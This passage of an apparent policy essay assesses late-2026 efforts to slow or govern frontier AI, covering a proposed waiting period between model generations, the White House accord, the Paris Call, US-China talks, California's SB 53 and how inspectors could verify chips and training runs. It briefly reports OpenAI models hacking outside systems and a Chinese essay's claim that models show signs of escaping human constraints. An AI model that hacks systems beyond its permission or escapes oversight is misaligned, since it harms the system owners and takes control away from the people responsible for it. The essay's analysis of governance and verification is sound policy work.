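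The real delay would be shorter, because research continues with the old model during the wait. Suppose each new model makes research one and a half times as fast as the one before. During a 14-day wait, a company would do work with the old model that would have taken a little over 9 days with the new one, so it would lose less than 5 days per model, or 28 days over six models. A 90-day wait would delay it by 30 days per model, or 180 days over six.

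President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company must monitor what its models can do and prevent them from hacking, set up an internal team to check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

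On 3 December the six companies agreed to deadlines. By 31 December each will form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for the controls, and will aim to have held a board committee meeting. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. None of these commitments limits how fast a company may build stronger models.

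Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

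Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify the risks, though he has no power to make them negotiate.

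### China and the United States

China's planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). That month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The essay shows that concern about losing control of AI has reached the party's own press, but it doesn't commit China to slowing down.

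The US and China have made a few narrow arrangements on AI. In May the US Treasury secretary said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. In September the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Washington and Moscow set up their own hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the partial test ban, but the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments first. The US and China have mostly moved apart on AI policy in 2026, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes.

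### Laws and government controls

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines for violations. Like the European Union's AI law, SB 53 doesn't limit the pace of development. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines how the state is putting SB 53 into practice.

The federal government has kept models from customers, but for other reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. A company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, so controls on release may do little to slow research.

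### The four tests

The July signers wanted the ability to slow down, Amodei wants a slower pace now, and the companies in the accord promised safer products. Because these aims differ, anyone who later claims credit for steering AI will have to say which one the outcome matched.

The clearest voluntary sacrifices are OpenAI's partial pause and Anthropic's delay of six weeks or more. Even Anthropic's delay did not worry investors, since its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Hiring an auditor, by contrast, costs a company of Anthropic's size almost nothing.

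Nobody can yet tell whether these efforts have changed the path of AI. Only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have trained its next model. A forecast made before a slowdown could be used to estimate what would have happened without it, but Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts by more than a year during 2026.

It looks doubtful that efforts to steer AI will last in the United States. Trump scrapped Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). He also opposes federal AI legislation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house.

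### Objections to slowing down

Critics of a slowdown say it would hand the lead to rivals. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, though Nvidia earns its money by selling chips to companies in the race. The critics have a good objection to a long wait that only one country adopts. If American companies led by six months, the 90-day rule in the example above would use up the whole lead in six generations. The 14-day rule would use up less than a month over the same period.

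If both sides waited, the leader would keep its lead, so the country behind would have more reason to object. Bethe's advisers favoured a test ban in 1958 partly because it would preserve the American lead. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the American export controls on advanced chips. Chinese officials could reasonably see that as a proposal to keep China behind permanently, much as Soviet officials saw the Baruch Plan.

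Another objection is that the plans protect the companies that propose them. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules for their own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. A $5 million audit would be trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but would take a tenth of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were already unhappy in August that the government was keeping its framework for reviewing advanced models private.

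The objection applies well to audits and secret rules but poorly to the waiting period, which would mainly slow the companies with the strongest models. Lawmakers could also exempt small companies. A rule can still be good when its supporters stand to gain from it, as American producers' support for CFC limits showed.

Voluntary promises may lack force. The White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Internal checks have already failed once. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

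Outside auditors could help, but each company will choose and pay its own. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor's opinion piece, argues that without rules for auditors, careless ones will undercut careful ones. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether even Anthropic's arrangements for independent evaluators will produce meaningful oversight.

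Defenders of the accord call it a start. The Montreal Protocol also began with weak limits, but it included a procedure for tightening them and restrictions on trade. The accord has neither, only a vague reference to future laws. Downs and colleagues would expect companies to comply easily because the accord requires so little of them.

### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count. Nearly all the most advanced ones come from a few factories, mainly in Taiwan, and those factories depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A large data centre is hard to hide, because satellites can see the building and its cooling equipment, and it can draw as much power as a city. Smugglers can move chips, though, and millions are already in use.

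Recognising a training run is harder, since companies can use the same chips to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need records of what the chips were used for. Lawmakers have therefore used the number of calculations in a training run as a rough measure of danger. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H100, such a run would need about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. Including cooling, the chips would draw about 40 megawatts.

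Training compute is becoming a less useful measure of what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of the computing power used had typically been too high. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would not have covered those models, and outsiders watching data centres would have misjudged how much computing power they took to train.

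*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 29,000 chips to train today could be matched with about 4,800 in a year and 800 in two years. Those 800 chips would draw about 1 megawatt, little enough to hide in an ordinary office building. A cap on the size of training runs would have to shrink by a factor of six every year to hold capabilities steady.

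Kaplan also wrote that computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test new algorithms, so limiting the total number of chips a company may use would slow algorithmic progress too. Such a limit would also be easier to check than a limit on any single run, but companies would fight it much harder because it would take chips away from paying customers as well as researchers.

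Outsiders cannot detect a better algorithm, because it fits in a small file or in an engineer's memory. They also cannot check whether Anthropic's staff wait the required 14 days before using a new model for research, since that takes access to the company's internal records. Resident evaluators are therefore the most useful part of Amodei's proposal for verification. METR's eleven-week investigation of Anthropic shows that a company may accept close scrutiny. Rival governments are much less likely to accept it, since an inspector who saw the algorithms could take them back to their own country.

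### The eight conditions

| Condition | December 2026 | Could people create or keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state gains alone | partly | Yes for rules against AI that hacks, but probably not for a slower pace |
| Cheap substitute or tool | partly | AI built for single tasks could replace some general systems |
| Few decisive actors | yes | Only for a while, if training keeps getting cheaper |
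| Verification | partly | Yes for chips, but only with inside access for research |
| Visible harm | partly | Reporting incidents would reveal more of it |
| Payments or penalties | mostly no | Access to chips could serve as either |
| Revisable rules | yes | Voluntary rules are easy to change, but also easy to weaken |
| Measurable end point | no | Perhaps, with agreed tests of what models can do |

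Like the Castle Bravo fallout, the Hugging Face break-in turned a technical worry into something the public could see. In October the White House's AI task force told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If those reports became public, they could make AI's harms visible, as the baby teeth did for fallout. A public campaign called Team Human is already demanding an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). But the harm that most worries people like Pachocki, losing control of much stronger systems, may not be visible until it is too late to prevent.

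Attempts to steer AI so far have lacked penalties, although governments already have the means to impose them. A group of countries could sell advanced chips only to countries that accept inspections, much as members of the ozone treaty stopped trading CFCs with non-members. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, but it does so to stay ahead. To give China a reason to join a treaty, it would have to offer to lift those restrictions in return for inspections, which few people in Washington now propose.

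A more basic gap is that nobody has said how safe AI would have to be for a slowdown to end, whereas the campaigns against smallpox and atmospheric nuclear tests could both aim for zero. Even Anthropic's waiting period applies only to models that advance "the frontier of capabilities", and for now Anthropic decides which models do.
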